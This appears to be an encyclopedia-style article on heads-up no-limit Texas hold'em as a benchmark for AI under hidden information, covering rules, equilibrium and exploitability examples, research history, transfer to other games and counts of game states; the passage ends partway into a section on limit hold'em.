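# Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em as a test of AI under hidden information: rules, reduced variants and solution size

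## The rules of the game and the terms used to analyse it

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em (HUNL) is a form of poker. "Heads-up" means that two people play, and "no-limit" means that a player may bet anything up to all of the chips in front of them. Each player holds two private cards that the opponent cannot see. Five public cards are dealt in stages, and the players bet before the first stage and after each one. If neither player gives up, the player with the better cards at the end wins the chips. A player with poor cards can also win by betting as if they were good, because the opponent may give up.

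Researchers use HUNL to test programs that must act when some information is hidden. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) calls it the primary benchmark in the field. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program of the same name that beat professional players in late 2016. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, did the same in January 2017. General-purpose language models play less well, and all those tested in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) lost to a specialised poker program. The full game has more than 10^161 decision points, far too many to work through one by one, so researchers often test their methods on shortened versions that stop after two or three rounds of betting.

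### Cards and betting

The game uses a standard 52-card deck. The two players take turns as dealer, switching after every hand. A "hand" here means one complete deal, though poker players also use the word for the cards a player holds. Before the cards are dealt, the dealer puts a forced bet called the small blind into the pot, and the other player puts in the big blind, which is twice as large. Without these bets, a player could fold every hand until dealt a pair of aces and lose nothing by waiting.

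Each player then receives two private cards, and the first betting round, called the pre-flop, begins. Three public cards follow, face up (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each step. The dealer acts first before the flop and second in the other three rounds. Acting second is an advantage because the dealer sees the opponent's move before choosing one.

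If neither player has given up by the end of the fourth round, both turn over their private cards in a showdown. Each player makes the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five public cards. From weakest to strongest, the categories are high card (none of the other categories), one pair, two pairs, three of a kind, straight (five ranks in sequence), flush (five cards of one suit), full house (three of one rank and two of another), four of a kind and straight flush. If both hands are in the same category, the one with the higher ranks wins. Suits have no order, and players with equal hands split the pot.

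A player has up to three options each turn: fold, call or raise. Folding gives up the pot and ends the hand without either player having to show cards. Calling matches the opponent's wager, and is known as a check when there is nothing to match. Raising matches the wager and adds more, and the first such wager of a round is called a bet. A call or two checks normally end the round, but if the dealer calls the big blind before the flop, the other player may still check or raise.

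No-limit hold'em differs from limit hold'em, the older research game, in its rule on bet sizes. In limit, every bet has a fixed size and a player never has more than three options. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) gives the exact no-limit rule. A player may bet any whole number of chips from a minimum up to everything they have left, which is called going all-in. The minimum for the first bet of a round is one big blind. After that, a raise must exceed the call by at least the size of the previous bet or raise. A player may always go all-in, even with too few chips to reach the minimum. The opponent of an all-in player can only call or fold, and after a call the remaining public cards are dealt with no further betting.

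### The competition rules

Researchers take the blind and stack sizes for these rules from the Annual Computer Poker Competition (ACPC), in which research groups entered programs against one another from 2006. Its no-limit event began in 2007 with blinds of 1 and 2 chips and stacks (each player's supply of chips) of 1,000. The stacks fell to 400 in 2009. In 2010, as Johanson recounts, the competitors chose to raise the blinds to 50 and 100 and the stacks to 20,000. This kept the stack at 200 big blinds but gave the players many more bet sizes to choose from. The competition ended in 2018, but its last set of rules is still the standard, and the public testing service that Provost and colleagues opened in 2026 uses it.

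Under ACPC rules, both players start every hand with 20,000 chips, and a running total records their wins and losses. This format is called Doyle's game, after the professional poker player Doyle Brunson. In ordinary poker for money, a player who wins 5,000 chips keeps them on the table, so the next hand starts with stacks of 25,000 and 15,000, and neither player can win more than 15,000 from the other. Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen (2008), in *A heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em poker player*, stress how strongly the number of chips affects the optimal strategy. Resetting the stacks makes every hand a new deal of the same game. Moravčík and colleagues explain that the rule exists to make each hand an independent sample. The average result over many hands therefore estimates one fixed quantity, provided that neither player changes how they play.

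That proviso can fail, because players may remember earlier hands. The poker event for language models in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) resets the stacks before each hand, to 100 big blinds instead of 200. But the models play episodes of 100 hands, read a record of all earlier hands in the episode, and learn both players' private cards after each hand, so they can adapt to each other. This makes hands within an episode depend on one another, so *Game Arena* treats the whole episode as the unit when computing confidence intervals.

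### One hand in chips

Suppose Ann is the dealer and Ben has the big blind, under ACPC rules. Ann holds the ace and five of spades and has put in 50 chips. Ben holds the king and ten of diamonds and has put in 100. In the table, an amount after "to" is the total the player will have put in during that round.

| Round | Player | Legal actions | Choice | Pot afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-flop | Ann | fold; call 50; raise to 200–20,000 | raises to 300 | 400 |
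| Pre-flop | Ben | fold; call 200; raise to 500–20,000 | calls | 600 |
| Flop: K♠ 8♠ 3♥ | Ben | check; bet 100–19,700 | checks | 600 |
| Flop | Ann | check; bet 100–19,700 | bets 400 | 1,000 |
| Flop | Ben | fold; call 400; raise to 800–19,700 | calls | 1,400 |
| Turn: J♣ | Ben | check; bet 100–19,300 | checks | 1,400 |
| Turn | Ann | check; bet 100–19,300 | checks | 1,400 |
| River: 6♦ | Ben | check; bet 100–19,300 | bets 1,000 | 2,400 |
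| River | Ann | fold; call 1,000; raise to 2,000–19,300 | raises to 4,000 | 6,400 |
| River | Ben | fold; call 3,000; raise to 7,000–19,300 | calls | 9,400 |

At her first decision, Ann can fold, call or raise to any of 19,801 totals, for 19,803 legal actions in total. Gilpin and colleagues counted 999 legal actions in the same way for the smaller game used in the 2007 competition. Ann's raise to 300 is 200 more than Ben's 100, so if Ben raises again, he must raise by at least another 200, to a minimum of 500.

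On the flop Ann has four spades and needs one more for a flush, but no fifth spade comes. By the river she has nothing better than an ace, and her raise to 4,000 is a bluff, which can win only if Ben folds. He calls with his pair of kings and takes the pot. Half of the 9,400 chips in it were his own, so he gains 4,700 and Ann loses 4,700.

The all-in exception would have applied if Ann had bluffed with a bigger raise. If she had raised to 15,000, she would have added 14,000 to Ben's bet, and an ordinary re-raise would have had to reach 29,000. Ben had only 19,300 chips for the round, so he could have raised only by going all-in, to 19,300.

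Throughout the hand, Ann and Ben each saw their own two cards, the public cards and every bet. Neither saw the other's cards before the showdown. If Ben had folded on the river, he would not have found out that he was ahead.

### Information sets and strategies

Johanson uses "game state" to mean the complete history of a hand up to a given point, including both players' private cards and every bet in order. At his last decision, Ben can see seven cards, so Ann's two come from the other 45, and there are 45 × 44 / 2 = 990 possible pairs. Each pair gives a different game state, and Ben cannot tell which of the 990 he is in.

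These 990 cases form one information set, the set of all game states that the player to act cannot tell apart. Ben must make the same decision in all of them. He cannot call when Ann has the ace and five of spades and fold when she has a pair of eights, which would beat him with the eight on the board.

A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. It assigns a probability to each legal action at every information set. Brown and Sandholm write σ(I, a) for the probability of taking action a at information set I, and for each I these probabilities add up to 1. Ben's last decision offers 12,303 legal actions: fold, call, and raises to every total from 7,000 to 19,300. His strategy there is a list of 12,303 numbers, though most of them may be zero. A full strategy has such a list for every information set where the player could have to act, including the many that will never come up in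 play. Because the seats alternate, a program needs one strategy as dealer and another as big blind.

The 990 possible hands are not equally likely, since Ann's bets are evidence about her cards. If Ben knew her strategy, he could calculate the probability of each hand with Bayes' rule, as *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) describes. He would start by assigning equal probability to every private hand that his own cards allow. After each of Ann's actions, he would multiply each hand's probability by the probability that she would take that action with that hand, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. When a new public card appeared, he would rule out every hand containing it.

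The resulting distribution is Ann's range. If she would raise to 300 with the ace and five of spades 80% of the time, but with the seven of clubs and the two of diamonds only 5% of the time, then after that raise she is 16 times as likely to hold the ace and five as the seven and two.

### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

We can calculate by hand what the probabilities in a strategy should be for a simplified version of Ann's river decision. Ben has just bet 1,000, and the pot stands at 2,400. Suppose that Ann is equally likely to have a hand that beats Ben's kings or a missed draw that loses to them, and that both players know this. With the winning hand she raises to 4,000. With the losing hand she either folds or makes the same raise as a bluff. If she raises, Ben can only call or fold. His kings are a bluff-catcher, which *PokerSkill* (2026) defines as a hand that usually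 loses to bets made with good cards but can beat bluffs.

If Ann never bluffs, Ben should fold to every raise. If he does, she should bluff every time. Then he should always call, and she should stop bluffing. Any pair of fixed choices therefore gives one player a reason to switch, and play is stable only when both choose at random with the right frequencies.

Ben must pay 3,000 to win 6,400, so calling and folding are worth the same to him when Ann makes 3,000 bluffs for every 6,400 raises with a winning hand. Since she gets winning and losing hands equally often, she should bluff with 3,000/6,400, or about 47%, of her losing hands. Ann risks 4,000 to win 2,400, so bluffing and folding are worth the same to her when Ben calls with probability 2,400/6,400, or 37.5%. At these frequencies neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, which makes the pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium.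 In this equilibrium Ann wins 1,762.5 chips on average, counting from the moment of her decision.

A best response is the strategy that wins the most against a fixed, known strategy. If Ann bluffs with every losing hand, Ben's best response is to call every time. She then wins 5,400 with her good hands and loses 4,000 with her bad ones, for an average of 700, which is 1,062.5 less than she would average at equilibrium. That shortfall is the exploitability of her strategy, written v − u(σ, BR(σ)), where v is what an equilibrium strategy wins against its own best response, BR(σ) is the best response to the strategy σ, and u(σ, BR(σ)) is what σ wins against that response. If Ann never bluffs, Ben's best response is to fold to every raise. She then averages 1,200, so her exploitability is lower, at 562.5.

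In HUNL itself, a best response is usually far too hard to compute. Lisý and Bowling found an exception for the strategy that calls every bet and never raises. The best response to it is to wait until all five public cards are out and then go all-in whenever the chance of winning exceeds one half. This happens in half of all hands, and the all-in player wins about three quarters of those bets. The average gain is half a stack in those hands, or a quarter of a stack per hand overall. With stacks of 200 big blinds, always calling therefore has an exploitability of roughly 50 big blinds a hand.

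An actual opponent may win much less than a best response would. When Provost and colleagues had an agent that only checks and calls play against their program, GTO Wizard AI, the agent lost about 2.4 big blinds a hand, a twentieth of what the best response would have won. GTO Wizard AI approximates an equilibrium and does not adjust to its opponent. Rock-paper-scissors, which Provost and colleagues use as an illustration, is the extreme case. A player who picks each of the three moves at random one third of the time is at equilibrium and breaks even against everybody, including an opponent who always plays rock, whom a best response would beat in every round. So a player's losses to a near-equilibrium opponent can badly understate that player's exploitability.

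### Why an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average

An equilibrium strategy is appealing because it guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. HUNL is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose that in some equilibrium the dealer wins an average of v chips a hand, where v may be positive or negative, so the other player wins −v. By the definition of an equilibrium, the opponent cannot gain by changing strategy while the dealer's stays the same, so the dealer still wins at least v. By the same argument, the big blind's equilibrium strategy wins at least −v against any dealer. A player who uses both strategies and deals every second hand therefore averages at least (v − v)/2 = 0 chips a hand.

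Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) point out in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* that v is intractable to compute in games as large as poker. They measure the exploitability of a program that plays both seats by averaging what a best response wins against it in each seat, which cancels out v. A program at equilibrium scores zero on this measure, and any other program scores more.

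An equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average over the deal, but a player using it can still lose during a long run of bad cards. It may not win as much as possible from a weak opponent. The guarantee also holds only for two players, because with a third at the table, the chips that one opponent gives up may go to the other opponent.

### Units and the cost of always folding

Researchers and players count winnings in big blinds because a chip total means little without the size of the blinds. Ben's gain of 4,700 chips, for example, is 47 big blinds. Over a match, researchers usually give the average result in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb/hand (Moravčík and colleagues write mbb/g, for "game"). Poker players prefer big blinds per hundred hands, or bb/100. One bb/100 equals 10 mbb/hand.

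Moravčík and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a professional should aim to win at least 50 mbb/hand, or 5 bb/100. At blinds of 50 and 100, that is five chips a hand. Ben's single pot equalled the winnings from 940 hands at that rate, which suggests how much luck can affect a short match.

Folding every hand provides a useful baseline for judging losses. A dealer who folds at once loses the small blind, which is half a big blind. In the other seat, a player who folds to any bet loses at most one big blind. The seats alternate, so the average loss is at most (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 big blinds a hand, or 75 bb/100 (750 mbb/hand). A program that loses faster than this would do better by folding every hand.

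The figure is an upper limit because the opponent does not always bet. If the opponent is the dealer and folds first, the player who meant to fold wins the small blind instead. Provost and colleagues tested an agent that always folded, or checked when it faced no bet, and measured its loss at 64.6 bb/100. An opponent who folded one hand in seven from the small blind and raised the rest could explain this loss. The agent would then lose 0.5 big blinds a hand as dealer and about 0.79 in the other seat, an average of 64.3 bb/100.

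## Why hidden cards make the game hard, and why researchers chose poker

A chess player who takes over a half-finished game can work out the best move from the position alone. Apart from details such as castling rights, it does not matter how the pieces got there or what the players could have done instead. Programs for chess and Go rely on this when they search forward from the current position. Brown and Sandholm add that researchers used it to solve checkers by splitting the game into smaller, independent games.

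Poker is harder than chess to split into parts that can be solved separately. The closest equivalent of a chess position is a subgame, which is the rest of the game after a given sequence of bets and public cards, including every private hand the players could hold. The best strategy in a subgame can depend on what the players could have won in parts of the game they can no longer reach.

Hidden cards make poker harder to solve than its size suggests. The limit version of heads-up hold'em has about 3.16 × 10^17 game states, fewer than checkers. Yet researchers solved checkers in 2007 and limit hold'em only in 2015, according to *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017). A program first beat poker professionals in a meaningful match 17 years after the checkers program Chinook first won a game against champion Marion Tinsley. These dates somewhat overstate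 the difference in difficulty, because computer scientists did not study poker strategy in detail before 1992, according to *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker* (Billings, 2006).

### Coin Toss

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem using a game they call Coin Toss, which is small enough to solve by hand. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only Player 1 sees it. Player 1 then chooses to sell or play. Selling ends the game with a payment that depends on the coin. If Player 1 plays, Player 2 must guess how the coin landed. The table gives Player 1's winnings in dollars, and Player 2 always loses the same amount.

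| Coin | Player 1 sells | Player 1 plays, Player 2 guesses heads | Player 1 plays, Player 2 guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +0.50 | −1 | +1 |
| Tails | −0.50 | +1 | −1 |

Everything after the decision to play is a subgame. Taken alone, it is symmetrical, so the obvious strategy for Player 2 is to guess each side half the time. Player 1 then averages zero from playing, whichever way the coin landed. But Player 1 can sell for $0.50 when the coin lands heads and play when it lands tails, which earns an average of $0.25 a game.

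Suppose that Player 2 guesses heads with probability q. Playing is then worth (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q to Player 1 if the coin landed heads, and 2q − 1 if it landed tails. With q = 1/4, these values are $0.50 and −$0.50, the same as selling, so Player 1 averages zero with any strategy. Player 2 cannot push the average lower, because Player 1 can get zero by always selling. Guessing heads 25% of the time and tails 75% is therefore optimal. For any other q, Player 1's best average is |q − 1/4| dollars a game, so always guessing heads can cost Player 2 an average of $0.75 a game, and always guessing tails can cost $0.25.

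If the two payments for selling are swapped, Player 1 loses $0.50 by selling heads and gains $0.50 by selling tails. Player 2 still has the same information, choices and payoffs in the subgame. But if Player 2 still guesses heads 25% of the time, Player 1 can average $0.50 per game by playing every heads and selling every tails. Player 2's optimal strategy is now to guess heads 75% of the time and tails 25%. A method that used only the subgame would give the same answer for both versions of Coin Toss, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

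Player 2 also can't choose a strategy just from the probability that the coin is heads given that Player 1 chose to play. Under the original payments, one equilibrium strategy for Player 1 is to play half the time with heads and half the time with tails, which leaves Player 2 facing heads and tails with equal probability. Every way of guessing then averages zero, so the probabilities give Player 2 no reason to prefer guessing heads 25% of the time to 50% or 100%. The reason to prefer 25% is that if Player 2 guessed heads more often, Player 1 could start selling every heads and playing every tails.

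A program solving a poker subgame therefore needs an estimate of what the opponent could have won elsewhere, as well as the opponent's range. Programs usually take this estimate from a rough solution of the whole game and build it into an enlarged version of the subgame. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that these enlarged subgames typically have infinitely many equilibria, which are equally good in the enlarged subgame but can differ greatly in the full game. In tests on several standard games, choosing carefully among them sometimes cut the exploitability of the overall strategy by more than half.

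### A pot-sized bet on the river

In poker, the counterpart of selling is whatever a player could have done instead of betting. In a simpler river decision than the one in Ann and Ben's hand, the pot holds 1,000 chips, and Ann can either check or bet exactly 1,000. If she checks, there is a showdown. If she bets, Ben can call or fold. Ben knows from the earlier betting that Ann has one of 80 equally likely private hands, of which 20 beat his and 60 lose to it.

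Ann should bet with all 20 winners, since a bet wins the pot just as a check would and may win another 1,000 chips. Suppose she also bluffs with n of the losers. Compared with folding, Ben loses 1,000 chips by calling against each winner and gains 2,000 by calling against each bluff. At equilibrium, as in the earlier example, calling and folding must be worth the same to him, so 2,000n = 20 × 1,000, which gives n = 10. One third of Ann's bets are then bluffs.

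Ben's calling frequency, c, must likewise make Ann indifferent between bluffing and checking with a losing hand. A bluff wins 1,000 chips when Ben folds and loses 1,000 when he calls, while checking wins nothing. Setting 1,000(1 − c) − 1,000c = 0 gives c = 1/2, so Ben should call half the time.

For a pot P and a bet B, the same steps show that the share of Ann's bets that are bluffs should be B/(P + 2B), and that Ben should call with frequency P/(P + B). If Ann bets half the pot, a quarter of her bets should be bluffs and Ben should call two thirds of the time. If she bets twice the pot, 40% of her bets should be bluffs and Ben should call one third of the time.

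Ann's bluffs earn nothing on average at these frequencies, but they make her good hands more profitable, because Ben has to call often enough to keep her from bluffing more. Each good hand earns her 1,500 chips on average, so she averages 375 chips across all her hands. If she never bluffed, Ben would fold to every bet and she would average only 250.

How often Ann should bluff with one losing hand depends on the other hands she could have held. Suppose the earlier betting had left her with 40 possible winners instead of 20, and the same 60 losers. She should then bluff with 20 losers, so the probability of bluffing with each one rises from 1/6 to 1/3, even though that hand, the public cards and the size of the bet are unchanged. With more than 120 winners, she could bluff with every loser and Ben should still always fold. A program therefore has to plan for its whole range at once, not just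 for the cards it holds.

Ann could pick ten of the 60 losing hands in advance and always bluff with those, instead of tossing a coin each time. Ben cannot see which hand she has, so he still could not predict her bluffs. Billings notes that players can reach the right balance in different ways, so a poker situation generally has no single best move.

As in Coin Toss, Ben's best strategy depends on what Ann could have gained by not betting. If a rule gave Ann 100 of the 1,000 chips in the pot whenever she checked a losing hand, a bluff would have to earn 100 chips to be worth making. Ben's calling frequency c would then have to satisfy 1,000(1 − c) − 1,000c = 100, which gives c = 45%. He should call less often than before, even though the possible outcomes after Ann bets are the same. Real poker has no such rule, but what a player gives up by betting similarly varies with the hand and with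 the other options available earlier.

### From von Neumann to the computer competition

Mathematicians were doing calculations like these long before the first poker programs. Ferguson, Ferguson and Gawargy, in *Uniform(0,1) Two-Person Poker Models*, trace them to a 1938 book by Émile Borel and to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In these models each player receives a random number between 0 and 1 instead of cards. Borel and von Neumann both wanted to explain bluffing mathematically. Von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, thought games such as chess left out something important. Bowling and colleagues quote him as saying in conversation, "Real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception".

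For decades few computer scientists took up the full game. Nicholas Findler was an exception. He worked on and off for 20 years on a program for five-card draw, another form of poker, and tried to model how people think. Billings, Papp and colleagues (1998), in *Poker as a Testbed for Machine Intelligence Research*, judged that his simplifications had nullified many of the potential benefits. A year earlier, the chess machine Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov by examining 200 million positions a second. The researchers thought this only confirmed what people had expected of brute-force search for decades, and they wanted a game that did not depend mainly on search. They chose Texas hold'em, which they described as the most strategically difficult of the widely played forms of poker.

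Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer built a system that could find optimal randomised strategies for small two-player games with hidden information. In 1997 they doubted that full-scale poker would ever be solved, writing that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so". In 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em. By "essentially" they meant that someone playing 12 hours a day for 70 years could not distinguish their strategy from an exact equilibrium with 95% confidence.

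Much of the work in between centred on the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The first, in 2006, was for heads-up limit hold'em only, and five teams entered. Littman and Zinkevich, in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, report that the University of Alberta's program, Hyperborean, beat every opponent. Among the three programs below it in one of the two tournaments, BluffBot beat Monash BPP, Monash BPP beat Teddy, and Teddy beat BluffBot. A program's results therefore depended partly on its opponents, and the organisers used both total winnings and matches won to rank the entrants.

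The organisers added no-limit in 2007, and the competition that year drew 43 programs from seven countries, according to AAAI, the artificial intelligence association whose conference hosted it. In *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, Johanson (2016) called heads-up no-limit the natural next variant to consider once researchers had solved the limit game, though he thought solving it directly was entirely infeasible at the time.

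### The case for poker as a testbed

Some of the arguments for poker apply to many games. In his 1995 master's thesis, *Computer Poker*, Billings lists clear rules, a specific goal and measurable results. He calls poker "logistically simple yet strategically complex". A program that plays legally is easy to write, so researchers can spend their time making it play well. In *Computer poker*, Rubin and Watson (2011) make the same points about games in general and add that poker involves hidden cards and chance.

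The 1998 paper by Billings and colleagues made a more specific argument. It compared poker with practical activities such as financial trading, business negotiation and forecasting, and named six features that they share:

- Players have imperfect knowledge, because the opponents' cards are hidden.
- Several agents compete with one another.
- Players have to manage risk when they decide how to bet.
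- They gain by finding patterns in an opponent's play and exploiting them.
- They can deceive, by bluffing or by varying their style.
- They receive unreliable information, because their opponents deceive them too.

Scoring by money is part of what makes poker a test of risk. A narrow win in chess counts as much as a crushing one, but a poker player must consider the size of each pot. Billings and colleagues give the example of a player on the river who has a 20% chance of holding the best hand and must pay $20 to call. Calling gains $4 on average if the pot holds $100 but loses $4 if it holds $60, so the right decision depends on the pot as well as the chance of winning. AAAI gave this as a reason for its competition in 2010, saying that poker players want "to maximize utility instead of simply winning".

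Billings counts the random deal among poker's valuable features, because many real decisions involve luck, but he concedes that luck also makes players hard to assess accurately. Folding makes it harder for programs to learn from experience, because a program may never find out whether its fold was a mistake.

The game also has many skilled human players. Bowling and colleagues put the number of poker players worldwide at more than 150 million, and professionals play heads-up hold'em for high stakes. Researchers can therefore measure a program against experts, which they could not do with a game invented in a laboratory.

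Finally, researchers can adjust the size of the problem. Kuhn poker, with three cards and a single bet, has only 12 information sets, and a person can solve it on paper. Leduc hold'em, with six cards and two betting rounds, has 288. The no-limit game is at the large end of the range. Johanson describes games in general as a "tractable gradient" towards real tasks, along which researchers can increase the size, the hidden information or the number of players. Researchers can also check a method on a small version of poker, where they can compute the exact answer, before they trust it on a large one.

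### What the heads-up game leaves out

Heads-up poker lacks some of the features on the 1998 list. Billings and colleagues were considering a table of eight to ten players, and they thought it essential to model each opponent. They also warned that simplifying a game could remove the activities that researchers want to study. The two-player game has only one opponent, and a program that approximates an equilibrium does not need to model that player. Such programs are good evidence that computers can calculate sound strategies under hidden information, but much weaker evidence that computers can recognise and exploit another player's habits, which was a large part of the original case for studying poker.

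The restriction to two players matters because an equilibrium strategy's guarantee against losing on average depends on it. With more players, coalitions can also form. Most negotiations differ from poker in another way: they are not zero-sum, since both sides can gain from a deal. In poker with more than two players, the program Pluribus reached superhuman play in 2019. But Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, say that Pluribus would not have been feasible without poker-specific shortcuts. Its success is therefore weak evidence about other games with many players. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) attempts to extend subgame solving beyond two players.

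Another simplification is that every action in poker is public, and only the cards are secret. The second theorem in Brown and Sandholm's 2017 paper covers a program that solves subgames separately, using estimates of what each opposing hand is worth. If no estimate is wrong by more than Δ, the exploitability of the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ above the lowest that any change within those subgames could achieve. The theorem assumes that the game has no private actions, which rules out a business negotiation in which one party can make a secret side deal. It also rules out Stratego, a board game in which each player begins by secretly arranging 40 pieces.

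Poker also has very little hidden information compared with other games. Two cards from a deck of 52 make 52 × 51/2 = 1,326 possible private hands. A range is therefore a list of at most 1,326 probabilities, and a program can update all of them after every bet. The two players' hands together have 1,326 × 1,225 = 1,624,350 possible combinations, which fit easily in a computer's memory.

Zhang and Sandholm explain that most subgame-solving algorithms, including those behind the breakthroughs in no-limit hold'em, have to reason about the whole common-knowledge set. Here that set is the 1.6 million possible deals, since both players know that the true deal is among them, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. In Fog of War chess, where players cannot see most of the opponent's pieces, a common-knowledge set can contain 10^18 positions. Two of these positions can look unrelated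 and still be connected by nine steps of "I think that you think", and an older algorithm would have to work through those connections before it began. Poker also has a structure that lets a program's work grow with the number of hands one player could hold, instead of with the number of pairs of hands.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, make the same criticism of a family of methods that includes those of DeepStack and Libratus. These methods convert the hidden-information game into one based on public information, which takes more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. Sokota and colleagues conclude that this works only when that amount is small, as in hold'em. Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of the pieces, so no program could list them all.

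### What has carried over to other games

Poker is still a reasonable test because nobody expected one game to cover everything. Johanson sees it as a step towards harder problems, so what matters is whether methods from poker help with those problems. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some do, once researchers stop requiring them to list every possibility.

The clearest case is Obscuro, Zhang and Sandholm's program for Fog of War chess. It still solves a subgame before each move, using a version of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). CFR is a family of algorithms, developed largely on poker, that approximate an equilibrium through repeated self-play, shifting probability towards the actions that would have done better. Instead of building the common-knowledge set, Obscuro keeps a list of the positions that fit its own observations, usually up to a million, and samples at most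 a few hundred of them. It also discards positions that both players know the other has ruled out. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that this is not always sound in theory, because a discarded position may affect the right move. Obscuro scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program and was stronger than human players, including the world's best.

Other researchers have taken up this approach. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes a method that considers only the histories consistent with what one player has seen, rather than all those consistent with the public record. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) applies CFR to competitive Pokémon battles, where each side has information the other lacks. The program carries forward a belief about the opponent's hidden information and solves each decision as a small game, with a separate strategy for every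 hidden situation the opponent might be in. Poker programs treat ranges in a similar way.

For Stratego, Sokota and colleagues instead built Ataraxos, a program that learned through reinforcement learning, playing against itself and shifting towards decisions that led to wins. A separate neural network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos draws likely arrangements from this network and tests its candidate moves on each of them, so it never needs a complete list of possible arrangements. After training that cost a few thousand dollars, it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. The same techniques set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. Neither game is two-player and zero-sum, the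 setting on which the theory of heads-up poker depends.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports success with an even simpler method in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The researchers trained a neural network by self-play for seven days on four graphics processors, rewarding it only for winning. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. Lisý and Schmid had both worked on DeepStack, so they knew the poker methods well. This result and the one in Stratego weaken the claim that strong play under hidden information requires the techniques developed for poker. Neither result includes a measure of how much a best response could win against the program, which researchers can compute exactly in the smaller versions of hold'em.

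## Counting the game's states and decisions

Until 2013, researchers could only estimate the size of no-limit hold'em. Gilpin and colleagues estimated that the version used in the 2007 competition had about 10^71 game states. Johanson then published an algorithm that computes the size of such games exactly.

He reports three main measures: game states, information sets and infoset-actions. The number of infoset-actions is the total number of legal actions across all information sets, which equals the number of probabilities in a full strategy.

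All three are easier to count because the cards never affect which bets are legal. A player with two aces may bet the same amounts as a player with a seven and a two. Johanson could therefore count the deals and the betting sequences separately for each round and multiply them. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) builds the same separation into its formal definition of hold'em-style games.

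### The cards

A player can hold any of 1,326 private hands. The flop is then one of 50 × 49 × 48/6 = 19,600 sets of three cards, the turn one of 47 cards and the river one of 46. For an observer who sees both hands, there are 1,624,350 ways to deal the private cards, followed by 17,296 flops, 45 turns and 44 rivers. Multiplying round by round gives Johanson's figures:

| Deals counted | Pre-flop | Flop | Turn | River |
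|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hands visible | 1,624,350 | 28,094,757,600 | 1,264,264,092,000 | 55,627,620,048,000 |
| One player's view | 1,326 | 25,989,600 | 1,221,511,200 | 56,189,515,200 |
| One player's view, canonical | 169 | 1,286,792 | 55,190,538 | 2,428,287,420 |

On the river, the observer's figure is 990 times the player's, because the player cannot tell which of 990 possible hands the opponent holds, just as Ben could not when Ann raised him.

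The count ignores the order of the three flop cards, which are dealt together, but it tracks which card came on the turn and which on the river. This timing matters because a player who completes a flush on the flop bets differently from one who completes it on the river, even if the seven cards are the same. Ignoring the timing would divide the river figure by 20, to 2,809,475,760. Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen, in *Potential-aware automated abstraction of sequential games*, start from that smaller number when they sort river hands by their chance of winning.

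The last row merges deals that differ only in the names of the suits, which are strategically identical because no suit outranks another. Researchers call the merged versions canonical. Before the flop there are 169 of them, made up of 13 pairs, 78 combinations of two ranks in the same suit and 78 in different suits.

Ann's hand shows how the saving grows as more cards appear. Her ace and five of spades could have been in any of four suits, so four deals share one canonical form. The flop of K♠ 8♠ 3♥ adds a second suit, which could have been any of the other three, so 12 deals are now equivalent. The jack of clubs on the turn could have been in either of the two remaining suits, which raises the number to 24. It can go no higher, because four suits can be relabelled in only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways.

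Some deals have fewer equivalents because swapping two suits leaves them unchanged, as in Gilpin and colleagues' example of the four of clubs and four of hearts. They also show how to count canonical flops without listing every deal. Suppose a player holds the sevens of spades and hearts, and the flop has one card in either of those suits and two cards in one of the other suits. The single card can have 12 ranks and the other two can have 13 × 12/2 = 78 combinations of ranks, so there are 12 × 78 = 936 canonical flops of this kind. Each represents four actual flops, because there are two choices for each suit. Over all river deals, merging equivalent deals reduces the number by a factor of 23.1, close to the limit of 24.

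An equilibrium of the merged game is also an equilibrium of the original, so merging loses no accuracy. But a game this large is still very large after being reduced by a factor of 23. Fu and colleagues note that the low compression led researchers to methods that also group hands that are merely similar, which loses some accuracy.

### Limit hold'em

In the limit game, a round allows at most four bets, so a player may have to act after anywhere from zero to four of them. Each of these five cases can arise with or without a check at the start of the round, which makes ten betting decisions. Before the flop, the big blind counts as the first bet, which leaves eight.

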